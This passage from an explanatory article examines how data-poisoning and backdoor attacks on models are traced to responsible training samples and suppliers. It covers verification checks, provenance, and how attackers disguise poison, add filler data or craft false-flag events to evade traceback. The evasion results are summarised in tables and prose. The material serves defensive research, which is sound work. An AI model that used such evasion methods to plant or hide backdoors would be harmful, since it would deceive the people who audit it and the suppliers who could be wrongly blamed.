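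The second outcome does not rule out the samples as a cause either. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, the loop flagged about 8 of 20 poison files along with 154 clean ones, and removing them left the attack's success rate at 50%. In another, it flagged about 7 of 20 along with 163 clean ones, and the rate fell from 52% to 40% after they were removed. Gao and colleagues did not remove random files for comparison. But the rate was 53% after they removed the files flagged by another tracing method, which found only about three of the poison files, so the fall to 40% was probably a real but partial effect.

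### Other events with the same behaviour

The tracer can use the retrained models to check more events, such as photographs of other stop signs with a yellow note on them for the road-sign classifier, or other prompts that drew the same kind of response for a language model. If the behaviour disappears from all of them in the model retrained without the responsible set and survives in the random control, the set explains more than one odd input. If it disappears only from the original event, the set is incomplete or the other events have a different cause. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that identifying a single target of an attack was enough to disable the attack for almost all the other targets.

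It also helps to trace a second event from the beginning and compare the two responsible sets. Two random sets of 900 samples from a dataset of 50,000 would share about 16. If both were drawn at random from the same class of 5,000, they would share about 162. An overlap of 800 would be good evidence of a common cause, but it would not rule out an error that affects both tracebacks, such as the tendency Jia and colleagues found to flag benign images of a large target class.

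This check is of little use against triggerless poisoning, which targets one particular image. The model may have classified every other photograph of the same object correctly, so there may be no second misclassification to test.

### Reading the samples and finding their source

People should then look at the samples. A hundred stop signs with yellow squares and the label "speed limit" are almost certainly poison, and a person can easily pick out the ordinary speed-limit signs that the loop included by mistake. Clean-label poison is much harder to judge. The triggerless attacks in Shan and colleagues' main tests changed each pixel by at most 3%, so a picture that looks normal may still be poison.

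To find out who supplied the samples, the tracer checks them against provenance records, which show where the data came from. The comparison has to allow for how much each vendor delivered. A vendor that provided 4% of the speed-limit pictures but 85% of the responsible set deserves attention, whereas an 80% share of both does not, because a random selection of those pictures would look the same. Using shares of the whole dataset could mislead, since a vendor that specialises in speed-limit signs would stand out whenever the loop flagged benign pictures of that class.

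Even an accurate record shows only which channel a sample came through. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), which studied false entries in the memory of AI agents, notes that benign and poisoned content from the same channel would have the same source label. An attacker may also have altered the data on the company's own server after an honest vendor delivered it. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, would reveal this if the company had recorded one on delivery.

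The model's owner might also misstate which data it used. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) examines attacks in which someone falsely claims that a model was trained on a different dataset. An outside party can check the claim by recomputing each checkpoint from the previous one and the recorded batch of data. The check has to tolerate small numerical differences, which occur even between honest runs. Shan and colleagues regard reliable, tamper-resistant provenance for training data as an open problem.

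### Attackers who know the method

An attacker who expects a traceback may design the poison to defeat it. Shan and colleagues tested several such countermeasures, assuming the attacker could read all the training data and knew how the tracer computes signatures. The table compares the original attacks with the strongest reported versions that still worked at least some of the time. For the split poison, it shows the version with the greatest separation.

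| Countermeasure | Attack and dataset | Attack success | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison made to resemble benign data | Trojan, VGGFace | 99.5% → 28.3% | 99.5% → 95.9% | 98.9% → 96.7% |
| Poison made to resemble benign data | Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 86.1% → 8.7% | 98.4% → 95.9% | 96.8% → 95.1% |
| Added filler data | Trojan, VGGFace | 99.8% → 21.0% | 99.8% → 94.1% | 99.9% → 98.7% |
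| Added filler data | Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 86.1% → 13.1% | 98.4% → 94.3% | 96.8% → 96.6% |
| Poison split into two groups | Trojan, VGGFace | 99.8% → 97.1% | 99.8% → 97.3% | 99.9% → 96.9% |

The attack's success fell to zero when either of the first two countermeasures was pushed further. Splitting the poison into two groups barely weakened the attack, but the groups could be moved only a certain distance apart. Shan and colleagues think this is because the groups shared a trigger and a goal. When two attacks with different triggers and the same target label contributed to one event, precision and recall stayed above 98.4%. TaCT also had little effect. With up to half of the training data poisoned, precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92% under all the countermeasures.

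Shan and colleagues put the largest loss from a countermeasure at less than 4%, but the filler data lowered precision on VGGFace by 5.7 points. That is still a small loss, given that the attack now fails four times out of five.

Later attacks seem more likely to overturn the result for disguised poison than any of the others. *TraceGuard* (2026), which describes a poison filter for models trained on images and text, gives a reason to doubt it. Most of the disguises it tested either failed to hide the poison or ruined the attack, but one cut the share of poison that the filter caught from 100% to 12.7%. With that disguise, the attack's average success rate was 34%, compared with 26% for the original. The attacks by Qi and colleagues, which make poison and benign features overlap, might also defeat the loop.

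The results for split and overlapping poison could also change if a later attack taught one behaviour through two groups with very different signatures.

All of these countermeasures also target the clustering step, not the replay test. Rose and colleagues argue that the loop's approximate unlearning differs considerably from true unlearning and that an attacker can exploit the difference. An attacker may not even need to know the method. Gao and colleagues' main tests used eight code attacks, none of them designed to defeat the loop, yet the loop missed far more of the poison from these attacks than it did under any of Shan and colleagues' countermeasures.

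### Events crafted to incriminate a supplier

An attacker could also craft an input that the model misclassifies in such a way that the traceback wrongly identifies an innocent supplier's data as the cause. Shan and colleagues call this a false-flag attack. They expect it to be harder than an ordinary evasion attack, because the attacker would need access to the training data, but they did not test it. Gao and colleagues assume that the people who report events are honest, as do Rose and colleagues, so their results don't cover this risk either.

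Research on data attribution rarely considers participants who try to manipulate the scores, according to *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026). In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that data suppliers can inflate their scores to earn more. One of their attacks raised the payment a supplier would receive by between 185% and 643%. The party that runs the analysis can also cheat. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) describes how that party could train a model that has normal accuracy but gives chosen samples the influence scores it wants. An accused supplier would therefore have good reason to ask for an independent traceback.

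Rose and colleagues suggest using cryptographic commitments, which make any later change to a piece of data detectable. These could expose a report of something the model never did, but not a false flag in which the model really misclassified the crafted input.

The earlier checks offer some protection. A crafted event is a kind of evasion attack, so the first check might detect it, although the 2,000 inputs in Shan and colleagues' test were not designed to incriminate anyone. The retraining check is probably harder to fool, because the crafted input would have to still cause the error in models trained with new random seeds and in models trained without the random set, but not in models trained without the supplier's samples. Checking other events also helps, because innocent samples should not cause the same error on inputs that the attacker never touched.

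Shan and colleagues therefore require reliable provenance before anyone assigns blame, and human confirmation before any lasting decision. The loop identifies samples, but connecting them to a supplier requires a trustworthy record. Even then, the supplier may have unknowingly bought the poisoned data from someone else, and neither the loop nor the retrained models can show whether this happened.
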